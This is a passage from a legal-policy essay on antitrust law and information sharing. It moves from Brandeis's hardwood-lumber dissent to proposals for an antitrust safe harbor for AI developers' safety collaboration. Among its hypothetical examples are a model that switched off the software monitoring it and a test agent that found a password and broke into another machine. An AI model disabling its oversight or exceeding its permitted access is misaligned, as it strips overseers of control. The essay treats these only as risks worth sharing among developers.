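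Brandeis had reasoned similarly about workers. *Restructuring American Antitrust Law* (Phillips-Sawyer, 2023) describes how institutionalist economists defended labor unions as a necessary response to industrial firms' growing power, when courts were treating unions as cartels. Brandeis drew on their work to argue for changes in antitrust law. In his account of the lumber trade, isolated mills likewise needed to cooperate to deal with better-informed buyers on equal terms.

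However, the members were larger than his phrase "a multitude of small rivals" suggests. If 5 percent of the mills produced a third of the hardwood, the average member mill produced about nine times as much as the average outside mill. Most of the smallest producers were outside the plan.

Brandeis ended by warning that hardwood firms with a third of the market might merge if they could not even exchange reports. The Court had recently allowed one corporation to control half of the steel industry and another almost all of the shoe machinery industry. A merged hardwood company could set one price for all its mills without violating Section 1. Brandeis offered no evidence that any of the firms was considering a merger, and the danger is smaller now than in 1921 because Congress strengthened merger law in 1950. But a rule that is stricter about cooperation than about mergers still gives firms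 a reason to merge.

### A federal commission to examine agreements

Brandeis did not want openness to depend on firms' goodwill, so in testimony and writings between 1911 and 1914 he proposed that a federal commission examine trade agreements and make them public. He also believed that competition needed rules, and in *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918) he wrote the opinion upholding a grain exchange's limits on after-hours pricing. Crane's *How Much Brandeis Do the Neo-Brandeisians Want?* quotes him as saying that some wastes of competition "do not develop, but kill", and that the law should eliminate them by regulating competition.

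Congress created the FTC in 1914. According to Crane, Brandeis's vision made the commission a body that would gather facts from across the country, tell Congress how markets worked and cooperate with industry to improve them.

Filing reports with the government was a weak substitute for having a commission examine the plan. The hardwood association sent its reports to the DOJ, which sued anyway. A commission that studied the plan at the start might have told the association to stop asking about future production and to mail the weekly reports to buyers too. The firms would have known what to change before facing a lawsuit, and buyers would have seen what their suppliers were telling one another.

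Brandeis wanted the government to watch private cooperation, but not to run whole industries. In 1935 he joined the decision that struck down the industry codes of the National Industrial Recovery Act. Under that law, trade groups drew up rules for their industries and the president made them binding. Crane writes that Brandeis detested the act because it concentrated too much power in the federal government.

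### The DOJ's use of the case in 2023

When Mekki announced the DOJ's withdrawal, she cited *American Column* as the first of three cases in which courts had accepted claims against exchanges among fairly large groups of firms. She did not discuss Brandeis's dissent and had no legal duty to, since only the majority opinion is precedent. She took the case's 365 firms as proof that an exchange can harm competition even when a market has many sellers, whereas Brandeis thought that so many small, independent firms had no power to restrain trade.

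The case supports her only in part. Clarke condemned the weekly reports together with the meetings, the questions about future output and Gadd's advice, and he found that the firms had combined to restrict production and raise prices. Four years later, the Court approved the flooring association's exchange. *American Column* gives stronger support to Mekki's view that a third party can make an exchange more harmful, because Gadd did much more than add up numbers.

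Brandeis's admirers had departed from his view of information sharing long before 2023. Crane recounts that Justice Douglas, who took Brandeis's seat in 1939, repeatedly cited his writings on the "curse of bigness" in opinions against large companies. But Douglas also wrote the majority opinion in *Container*, which condemned an exchange much less elaborate than the hardwood plan. Khan claims in *The New Brandeis Movement* that Brandeis's philosophy prevailed well into the 1970s. If so, it prevailed without his tolerance for price exchanges. The neo-Brandeisians inherited his philosophy as Douglas and his colleagues had revised it.

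### The dispute over his legacy

The neo-Brandeisians' best answer is that they follow Brandeis's aim. Khan describes him as a champion of a democratic distribution of power and opportunity in the economy. Someone with that aim can approve of an exchange among hundreds of sawmills and still oppose one among five hospitals that own every bed in a city. The 1996 safety zone could have covered the hospitals' exchange. Brandeis never defended secret exchanges among very large firms, and his dissent contains an argument against them: "Wherever a dominant position has been attained, restraint necessarily arises."

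This is a good defense of ending protection for exchanges among dominant firms, but the withdrawal also ended protection for small hospitals and groups of doctors. A narrower safety zone, for firms that had a small combined market share and published their results, would have been closer to what Brandeis defended. In *Neo-Brandeis Goes to Washington*, Crane counts protecting small business among the movement's aims.

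Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan and a self-described skeptic of the movement, thinks its members borrow from Brandeis selectively. In his earlier essay, he asks whether they share Brandeis's hostility to big government as well as big business. He notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has invoked Brandeis against monopolies while supporting a vast expansion of federal programs. He also asks whether they will admit that breaking up large companies can raise costs, and whether they will follow the facts when the facts contradict their theories.

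Crane does not apply his tests to information sharing, but the lumber dissent is relevant to two of them. Brandeis was candid about costs, conceding that the plan may have raised prices. He also insisted on evidence, and complained that nothing in the record showed the firms had used the plan to restrain trade. By that standard, the DOJ's case in 2023 was weak, because Mekki cited no study of surveys that had followed the 1996 conditions. A Brandeisian agency might have collected such evidence first, since the FTC exists partly to do so.

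*Less would be more for tech antitrust* is harsher, calling the neo-Brandeisians "non-Brandeisians". It claims that Brandeis did not favor competition and supported exemptions that would let small businesses collude on price. Brandeis was more cautious in his lumber dissent, where he stressed that the hardwood firms competed vigorously and had not fixed prices, and defended their plan as a way to help them compete.

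In *The Lost Origins of Antitrust*, Magnuson (2026) criticizes both the neo-Brandeisians and their opponents for assuming that antitrust law has always been about promoting competition. He argues that the legislators behind the main antitrust statutes wanted to balance competition with cooperation, and to channel cooperation rather than eliminate it. The government's lawyers took the opposite view in *American Column*, where they read out dictionary definitions of competition and cooperation and told the Court that the two were directly opposed. If Magnuson is right about the history, Brandeis was closer to what Congress intended, but judges would still need a more specific test to decide which exchanges to allow.

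Paul (2020), also a law professor, comes closest to reviving Brandeis's argument in *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights*. She argues that antitrust law decides who may coordinate, and does not simply protect competition. A company that owns fifty sawmills may set the price at all of them, but fifty separate owners may not agree on a price. Paul calls the company's privilege the "firm exemption". She objects that current law favors control by a few large firms over cooperation among many small ones, which is close to Brandeis's warning about mergers. In *Antitrust and Coordination Rights*, Paul and Steinbaum add that the law bars small firms from looser forms of coordination that might help them stay independent.

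Critics have called antitrust reformers inconsistent for demanding more enforcement against large companies and less against small ones that cooperate. Paul replies that this is inconsistent only if the sole purpose of antitrust is to promote competition. If the law already grants rights to coordinate, giving more of them to small firms changes the allocation and needs no more justification than the current one. Her argument can explain how someone might oppose Agri Stats and still side with Brandeis on the hardwood mills. But it gives little support to either a blanket withdrawal that treated small and large firms alike or special protection for the largest AI developers.

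### His conditions applied to AI developers

Brandeis died in 1941 and never set out a general test for information exchanges. His dissent and his proposal for a commission suggest that he tolerated them when the firms were small, joined voluntarily, kept nothing from buyers or the public, and accepted public supervision. Applying these conditions to AI developers is an inference, and he might have disagreed with the results.

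Safety exchanges have an advantage over the hardwood plan because most of them need not include any competitively sensitive information. The mills told one another what they charged each customer, whereas a developer that explains how it keeps a model from describing how to make a nerve agent reveals nothing about its prices. Brandeis accepted weekly lists of sales, so he probably would not have objected to the subject of most safety research.

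Brandeis would have objected to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's four founders include Google and Microsoft, two of the largest corporations in the world, so an exchange among them fails the condition of small size. His remark about advice and command also fits the AI industry. If a large developer rents computing power to smaller ones and recommends a costly safety test to all of them, a start-up that depends on its data centers might feel that it had to adopt the test, even if it had a cheaper one that worked as well.

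An exchange that included small developers would be easier to defend on his grounds. A large developer can afford its own team to look for dangerous behavior in its models, much as a large lumber company could afford its own statisticians. A start-up with ten engineers would gain more from a shared incident report than Google would. His warning about mergers also applies, because teams within Google can share an incident report without any risk under Section 1. If a start-up could get such reports only by selling itself to Google, a rule against sharing would increase the concentration that Brandeis feared.

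Safety exchanges can usually meet the voluntariness condition. A developer can join a group, read its reports and still decide for itself how to train a model. Brandeis did not object to the hardwood association dropping firms that stopped reporting, so he would probably have accepted a similar rule for developers that take reports without contributing any. But a group that coerced its members, for example by threatening to cut off their computing power unless they adopted a recommended safeguard, would not meet the condition.

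Brandeis's defense of the hardwood plan would not cover a pacing agreement. He excused Gadd's warnings against overproduction because each mill remained free to ignore them. By the same reasoning, he might have accepted a public letter in which one developer urged the others to train larger models more slowly. But four developers who promised one another not to train a larger model would be making an agreement on output, and Brandeis defended the mills partly because they had made no such agreement.

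Whether an exchange meets the condition of openness depends on what the developers share. They can publish most safety research, and customers can use published evaluation results to choose between models, much as lumber buyers could have used the price reports. Incident reports are harder to publish safely, because attackers can use the details of a flaw that rival developers have not yet fixed in their own models. Brandeis valued openness partly because it protected buyers from extortion. A few weeks of secrecy during repairs would not give developers much chance to overcharge anyone, so he might have accepted a delay, but he had much less reason to accept a channel whose contents never became public.

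A private exchange, such as one run through the Frontier Model Forum, most plainly fails the condition of public supervision, at least by default. Developers could do what the hardwood firms did and send the FTC a copy of everything they share, including reports too dangerous to publish. This would bring them closer to what Brandeis had in mind but would give them no legal protection. The U.S. Supreme Court majority knew that the hardwood firms had sent reports to the DOJ and still ruled against them.

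## The case that AI developers need a safe harbor

Supporters of a safe harbor argue that antitrust law discourages safety exchanges even though most of them are probably legal. In their view, these exchanges reduce serious risks, but useful ones do not happen because nobody can be sure how courts would treat them and the possible damages make company lawyers cautious.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, makes this argument in his 2025 paper and more briefly in a 2026 Lawfare article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Tim Schnabel and Daniel Crane, the Michigan law professor who wrote the essays on Brandeis, make a similar case in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security in August 2026. Schnabel and Crane have a stake in the outcome, because they drafted an exemption for AI developers through the Law Reform Institute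 in 2025, and the institute later advised the sponsors of the Banks-Schiff bill, which would create such an exemption.

### How sharing could reduce risks

Felstead starts with competition between developers. If one developer spends three extra months testing a model, a rival that skips the tests may take its customers. All might prefer longer tests, but none wants to be the only one to wait. He quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up".

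This is a better argument for pacing agreements than for safety exchanges, because a developer that learns from a rival's mistakes is under just as much pressure to launch. Sharing instead makes safety work faster and more thorough. If one developer has spent a year learning to detect deception in its models, a rival might adopt the method in weeks. Felstead also expects developers that test one another's models to find problems that each company's own staff missed.

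Schnabel and Crane focus on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a more advanced one. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published evidence that Chinese labs were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese labs then released the resulting models for anyone to download. Users can cheaply undo any training such a model has to refuse dangerous requests, and the original developer can no longer monitor what they do with it.

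A single developer sees only part of such a campaign. Suppose a lab opens 3,000 accounts under false names, 1,000 with each of three developers. Each developer may mistake its 1,000 for ordinary customers. If the three shared information about the accounts, they might find that the accounts used the same networks and asked the same questions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that developers share signs of suspicious accounts, the networks behind them and hashed prompts. A hash is a code computed from a text, and two companies can compare hashes to see whether they received the same prompt without revealing it to each other.

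This example is stronger than most because the information is useful only if rivals pool it. But developers also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, since it reduces their sales, and a list of suspicious accounts is also a list of customers. An antitrust lawyer would want to examine both points before approving the exchange.

### Why uncertainty might stop them

Felstead concedes that courts would probably uphold most safety exchanges under the rule of reason. He is less sure about exchanges that include projected release dates or pricing plans. Testing a rival's unreleased model is also delicate, because the tester may be able to work out what the rival is about to sell. Since legality depends on the facts of each exchange, a lawyer cannot approve a whole category in advance. According to Schnabel and Crane, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers directly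 contact their counterparts at other developers.

Supporters of a safe harbor who say the agencies made the problem worse are mostly referring to the 2000 collaboration guidelines, not the health-care statements withdrawn in 2023. Schnabel and Crane think the guidelines, though not written for AI, gave developers some reassurance.

The uncertainty also predates the withdrawal. In a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what cooperation on safety the antitrust laws allow. The 2000 guidelines were in effect until the last three weeks of that year, so restoring them would not have answered Anthropic's question.

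Company lawyers have reasons to advise against an exchange even when they think it is legal. Suppose sharing an incident report would save a developer's rivals $10 million, and the reports it received in return would save the developer $500,000. Its lawyer sees a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $50 million in treble damages and fees. The expected cost is $1 million, twice what the developer would gain, so the lawyer advises against the exchange. The industry loses savings worth more than ten times the expected cost.

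In a 2024 analysis that Schnabel and Crane quote, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, similarly predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to allow much cooperation between ordinary employees of rival developers. Legal review also takes time, and a researcher who has to wait three weeks for permission to report a flaw may not bother to ask. Start-ups have the hardest time because they have fewer lawyers.

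Felstead points out that the agencies do not investigate competitors just for working together. Investigations are expensive, and the agencies have to choose among many possible cases. He thinks this is little comfort to a company in a legal gray area, and even less when the threat is a private lawsuit, since private plaintiffs do not share the agencies' priorities.

The last step in the argument is an empirical claim that useful exchanges do not happen. Schnabel and Crane rely partly on what employees of leading developers say in off-the-record meetings, which outsiders cannot check. They also acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. If so, a safe harbor would remove only one of several obstacles.

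### Help from the agencies

The agencies could act without Congress. Felstead suggests that they write new collaboration guidelines with a safety zone for AI safety research, or at least a promise to judge it under the rule of reason. They could also issue a short policy statement, as the DOJ and the FTC did for cybersecurity in April 2014. The two agencies acknowledged then that some companies were afraid to tell competitors about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law, and said that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

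Support for new guidance is broad. Schnabel and Crane list comments to the agencies' 2026 inquiry from the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, both on the free-market side of the debate. The research organization RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which study security threats, also asked for guidance on AI. But guidance is a smaller request than an exemption, so support for guidance does not imply support for an exemption.

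A developer can also ask the DOJ for a *business review*, in which the department states how it would respond to a specific plan. A review works for a project that will last for years, but it often takes months, as do the FTC's advisory opinions, so it is little use to an engineer who has found a flaw and wants to warn a rival within days. Congress has limited the liability of registered research ventures through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but the act's main protection requires a contract, which informal warnings between engineers usually lack.

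Schnabel and Crane argue that guidance would not be enough, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or state law. It would solve most of the problem if companies mainly feared the government. They add that judges applying the rule of reason give little weight to public safety as a justification. The low weight given to safety matters more for pacing agreements than for safety exchanges. A plaintiff challenging an exchange must first show harm to competition, and developers who shared only a method for detecting deception may have caused no harm that needs justifying.

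### The 2015 cybersecurity act

Twenty months after the 2014 statement, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act exempts private entities from antitrust law when they share a "cyber threat indicator", such as the address of a server used in attacks, or a defensive measure, such as a rule for blocking that server. The exemption also covers helping one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. It applies only if they act for cybersecurity purposes, and the threat must be to an information system or the data on it.

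Supporters like the act because it did not require a dramatic change in the law. Schnabel and Crane think it may not have greatly changed what companies could legally share, but it made the legal limits much clearer. Their view is consistent with the 2014 statement, in which the agencies had already said such sharing was generally acceptable.

The act would protect some safety exchanges today, such as a developer warning others which servers hackers had used to try to steal its model. It would probably not protect sharing a method for training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, because the danger is to people, not to a computer system. Distillation is harder to classify, because the attacker uses the model through the same channels as paying customers. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers certain safety research, while Schnabel and Crane say it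 does not cover the current set of risks. All three want Congress to settle the question.

The act's protection has also been unreliable. Congress originally set the act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, according to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that it has lapsed again since. In September 2026, Congress used a temporary funding bill to extend the act again, until December 11.

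MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that on November 1, a coalition of 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep a provision of the House's annual defense bill that would extend the act through 2035. If the final defense bill omits the provision, the act will probably need another temporary extension. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that in early December, negotiators were discussing a further funding bill that would last until late March. That bill would extend the act only if Congress again included it.

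A statute with an expiry date lapses unless Congress renews it. The agencies' 2014 statement has no expiry date and has stayed in effect throughout. During the act's lapses, companies that shared information about cyber threats were left with the statement, the kind of protection that the act's supporters had considered too weak.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill would protect

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on July 23, 2026, together with a Democrat and a Republican in the House. The bill takes its main sentence almost directly from the 2015 act. Two or more "non-Federal entities" would not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging information or assistance about a covered AI security risk, as long as they acted in good faith and only to deal with that risk. Assistance includes software,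 hardware, data and staff. The bill sets no minimum size, so it would protect a start-up as well as Google.

The bill lists six covered risks. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Covered risk | An exchange that might qualify |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distills, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Three developers compare accounts that they suspect of distillation |
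| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | One developer shows another which chemistry papers to remove from its training data |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a probable significant effect on security or public health | A developer reports that its model shut down a simulated power station during a test |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down | A developer explains how its model turned off the software that was monitoring it |
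| AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | Two developers compare their models' scores on a test of AI research |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or benefits one of the four countries | A developer warns others about a flaw that lets outsiders copy a model |

The list covers most of what developers mean by catastrophic risk, including deception that helps a model escape oversight. It leaves out many ordinary harms. A method for keeping a chatbot from encouraging suicide would not qualify, nor would a test for racial bias in a model that screens job applicants. Developers could still share such work, but they would have to rely on existing law.

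The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if the parties first send the DOJ written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The DOJ would have to keep the notice from the public. Developers that only exchange information would not have to notify anyone.

### The limits in the bill

An information exchange would lose its protection if it amounted to price fixing, market division, monopolization or a boycott, or if it included price or cost information. The last condition could rule out useful safety exchanges. Suppose one developer tells another that a new filter blocks 95 percent of questions about nerve agents but adds 5 percent to the cost of each answer. The rival needs the cost figure to decide whether to use the filter, but including it would remove the exchange's protection.

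The ban on boycotts could also cause problems. Three developers could tell one another which accounts they suspect of distillation and then decide separately whether to block them. An agreement that all three would block the accounts would be closer to a boycott. They might do better to treat that agreement as a limit on the use of AI and notify the DOJ, because the exclusions do not apply to the part of the bill that covers such limits.

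The Banks-Schiff bill does not list release dates among its exclusions. The 2015 act is stricter, since it also denies protection to exchanges of customer lists and of information about future competitive planning. Under the bill, developers that discussed release dates would have to pass the test of exclusive purpose, which allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of an action to serve other ends. A two-hour meeting about a security flaw would probably pass if an engineer mentioned a launch date once, but would fail if half an hour went to launch plans.

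The same test makes the bill's protection against distillation less certain than it looks. A developer that stops a Chinese lab from copying its model protects both national security and its own revenue, and a plaintiff could argue that protecting revenue was a substantial part of the purpose. A court might well reject this argument, since Congress would have named distillation in the bill for a reason, but the companies would still have to defend against it.

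The bill makes the exemption an affirmative defense, so the defendant must show that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill allows. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit its use for anything else. For example, it could let its safety team read an incident report but keep it from its sales staff. Schnabel and Crane think these conditions make abuse highly unlikely.

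But the conditions also mean the bill would do less to reduce developers' caution. It would make damages much less likely, but people could still sue. A company's purpose is a question of fact, which a judge usually cannot decide when asked to dismiss a lawsuit at the start, so a developer could spend millions of dollars on evidence and lawyers before it won.

An earlier draft, which the Law Reform Institute was working on in May 2025, had different terms. Felstead quotes it as protecting any exchange "for the purpose of preventing, investigating, or mitigating a frontier model risk", even if the exchange also had other purposes. In return, the DOJ and the FTC could have asked a court to stop any anticompetitive conduct that the draft protected from liability.

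The Banks-Schiff bill gives the government less power to stop an exchange. Only the attorney general may seek an injunction under the bill, and if the developers have proved their defense, the attorney general must show that the exchange will probably increase AI security risks overall. Harm to competition would not be enough. The government could not use the bill to end an exchange that served a real security purpose but also gave the largest developers an advantage over everyone else. The 2025 draft was better on this point because it would have let companies share without fear of damages while the agencies kept the power to stop an exchange that went wrong.

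The bill has no expiry date, so developers would not face the repeated deadlines of the 2015 act. But Congress would have no set time to check how companies had used the exemption.

### The attempt to attach it to the defense bill

Schiff and Banks first offered their exemption as an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. Few bills of this kind pass on their own, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for the last half century. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record for July 13, 2026, differs slightly from the bill that followed ten days later. Its clause on foreign countries did not name distillation, although the amendment covered the practice under unauthorized access. It also protected only the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, whereas the later bill protects the agreement itself.

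The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later. The next day, a motion to begin debate on the defense bill failed by 50 votes to 46. Senate Democrats opposed the motion because of military action involving Iran and the size of the bill, not because of AI. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year.

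By then a safe harbor had become politically harder to obtain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether it would strengthen the largest developers. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

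The administration's objection to a broad exemption may not apply to every part of the bill. In April, the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. A version limited to information about distillation and other security threats might therefore face less resistance than one that also protects agreements to delay new models.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders were close to releasing a compromise defense bill in early December. It was still unclear whether the bill would include the AI exemption. If Congress does not pass the exemption before its session ends in January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. The exemption has sponsors from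 both parties, so it could still pass, but many incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate technology companies.

### Whether an exemption would cast doubt on other exchanges

An exemption could backfire. If Congress protects exchanges about six kinds of risk, a plaintiff might argue that Congress must have considered those exchanges illegal before, and that exchanges about anything else are still illegal. A developer that shared its method for keeping chatbots from encouraging suicide could then be worse off than if Congress had done nothing, if that risk were not among the six.

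The text of the Banks-Schiff bill gives little support to this argument. It states that certain exchanges are not violations, but it does not state that any others are. It preserves private lawsuits over "any violation of the antitrust laws that is not exempt", so a plaintiff would still have to prove a violation. A developer that failed to qualify for the safe harbor would still be judged under the rule of reason, as it is today. Congress also sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about conduct that was already legal, which is roughly how Schnabel and Crane describe the 2015 act.

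Two features of the bill's drafting are less helpful. Its stated aim is to "establish the applicability of antitrust laws" to sharing information about AI risks, and a plaintiff could quote this as evidence that Congress thought such sharing was suspect. The bill also lists exchanges of price or cost information alongside price fixing, although exchanging prices is not illegal per se. Neither feature changes the law, but plaintiffs would cite both in their briefs.

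The objection is more serious as a prediction about company lawyers, who may treat the six risks as the limit of what is safe and refuse everything else more firmly than before. Supporters of the bill cannot easily dismiss this prediction, because their own case for a safe harbor assumes that lawyers are cautious and refuse exchanges that a court would probably allow.

Congress could reduce the danger by adding a sentence, which the bill now lacks, stating that the act does not affect the legality of exchanges outside it. The agencies could also issue guidance on the exchanges the bill leaves out, such as those about bias or suicide. A cautious lawyer would then have something to rely on for both kinds of exchange, although only those the bill covers would have protection against private lawsuits.

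## The case that existing law already permits safety exchanges

Amodei published his call for an antitrust waiver on September 12, 2026. Within a week, four current and former heads of the federal antitrust agencies had spoken against an exemption or questioned the need for one. Khan and Kanter had served under President Biden, and Ferguson and Stanley Woodward were serving under President Trump.

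Their reasons differed. Kanter and Woodward believed existing law allowed legitimate safety work. Ferguson distrusted the motives of the companies that wanted an exemption, and Khan wanted the government to enforce existing laws against AI companies.

### What the four enforcers said

Kanter made the most direct legal claim. On The Verge's *Decoder* podcast on September 19, he said that safety collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", as Mondaq quotes him. He also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. This second claim goes too far, because a developer that sees only a third of a distillation campaign may never recognize it, but his legal claim doesn't depend on it. Companies may have found the legal claim less reassuring because the DOJ, under Kanter, had withdrawn two sets of guidance on what competitors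 may do together.

Woodward, the third-ranking official at the Justice Department, took direct control of its Antitrust Division in late June without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. At an event in New York on September 17, he said that the agencies' existing cybersecurity guidance sets out how far companies can coordinate against hacking, and that the administration was considering whether to update it for AI. He also said that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting but that none had asked for one, as reported in Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

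The division had been more guarded in the spring, when Assefi ran it. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said his staff talked every day about how to keep AI companies from breaking the law through "information-sharing and collaboration". He was open to "creative solutions" but would not comment on reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against distillation. His remarks showed that the division was watching such exchanges but left its view of them unclear.

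Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University on September 15 that, in his personal opinion, "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he called the combination "moat-digging", said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of it, and thought the regulations would protect established developers from new competitors.

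This argument is about motive, and it gives developers little guidance on whether they may show a rival how to filter training data. Ferguson was also responding mainly to the idea of a coordinated slowdown. In *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Koenig (2026) describes the exemptions Ferguson doubted as ones that would let companies agree to limit AI development. His suspicion of those exemptions is reasonable, since a limit on development could protect the companies that are already ahead. There is less reason to suspect an exemption for warnings about security flaws, especially one that small developers could use too.

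Khan wrote on X on September 13 that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*). She was mostly discussing harm to the public. In her view, a company may be committing an unfair or deceptive practice if it releases AI agents without adequate means of detecting and stopping rogue ones (The Tribune, *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products*). Two weeks later, she told NPR that the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House were "laughably toothless" (WBOI, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026).

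Kanter and Woodward support the claim that developers can share safety information now better than Khan does. Her closest statement on the subject came in April 2024, when she chaired the FTC and said that AI companies had no exemption from the laws against collusion, according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*. She clearly opposes special treatment, but none of this shows that she thinks safety exchanges are legal.

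The liability Khan describes could also give developers a stronger reason to learn from their rivals' accidents, since they might have to pay for the damage their own agents cause. But it could discourage them from reporting their own accidents, because a plaintiff could use an incident report as evidence that the company knew about a flaw. An antitrust exemption would not remove that risk.

Many antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel about an exemption for slowing the release of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed one but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. Slowing releases carries more legal risk than sharing research, so people who saw no need for an exemption in that case would probably see even less need for one to share research.

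### Where existing law draws the line

Some safety exchanges require the parties to accept restrictions as well as share information. Suppose two developers test each other's unreleased models, and each promises not to use what it learns to improve its own products. The promise limits what rivals may do, but neither would give the other access to its models without it.

Courts call such a promise an *ancillary restraint*, a restriction subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. They judge it under the rule of reason, even if the same restriction would be illegal per se on its own. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, argues that this doctrine already protects agreements that prevent catastrophic risk. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks such agreements increase output and therefore help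 competition.

Lawrence's argument is strong for a promise like the one between the two testers, but it is harder to apply to a slowdown, where the restriction may be the whole purpose of the agreement. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down, since competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He suggests they could have emphasized joint work on safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a consequence of that work.

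Several carmakers cooperated on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them more thoroughly than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement, not for the joint engineering. Likewise, two AI developers could compare filters for questions about nerve agents, but they could not agree, to save computing power, that neither would block more than 95 percent of such questions. Roger Alford, a law professor and former DOJ antitrust official, warns that developers who agreed not to deploy safety measures could face similar accusations.

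One member of the Chamber's panel saw a problem with relying on existing law to distinguish good cooperation from bad, because the panelist doubted that agencies or courts may weigh safety against a loss of competition. The doubt rests on *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the rule of reason does not allow an argument that competition itself is dangerous. This is a serious difficulty for a pacing agreement, but it would not arise for an exchange that leaves competition as strong as before.

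### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

The DOJ and the FTC issued their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* on April 10, 2014. It covers technical facts about attacks and defenses, such as the internet address an attack comes from, the signature that identifies malicious software, or a way to block it. Companies may share these facts directly with competitors. The agencies set no minimum age for the information and no minimum number of participants, so one bank could tell another about an attack that was still going on.

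This makes the statement much more useful for incident reports than the withdrawn health-care conditions. The agencies could be more permissive because, they reasoned, cyber threat information is usually very technical and very different from current prices or business plans, so rivals are unlikely to use it to raise prices or cut output. Sharing it also helps companies protect their networks. The agencies would therefore apply the rule of reason, and they concluded that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

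The statement, like the 2015 cybersecurity act, covers a warning about servers that hackers used to try to steal a model. It also fits fairly well with a report that an AI agent found a password during a test and broke into another machine, because other companies' networks may have the same weakness. A method for training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents is not about a threat to a network, so a lawyer would have to argue by analogy. The analogy is good because the method is just as technical as a list of malicious servers and reveals just as little about prices.

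Evaluation results are a harder case. Mondaq considers discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training spending more likely to raise competition concerns. A score on a hacking test can be a safety finding and also reveal what a rival's next product can do. The 2014 statement gives developers little help in separating the two, which may be why Woodward was considering an update.

The statement is still in effect, but the agencies based part of their explanation on the 2000 collaboration guidelines, which they have since withdrawn. Their reasoning does not depend on those guidelines, because in *Gypsum* the Supreme Court also told judges to consider the nature of the information. Even so, an updated statement would be more convincing if the agencies based it on court decisions, or on new guidelines once they have written them.

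### Business review letters

To get a *business review letter* from the DOJ, a company must submit a written request before carrying out its plan. The request must describe the plan in full and include copies of the relevant agreements and an account of any oral understandings. The Antitrust Division can ask for more information or decline to answer. If it answers, it says whether it currently intends to sue.

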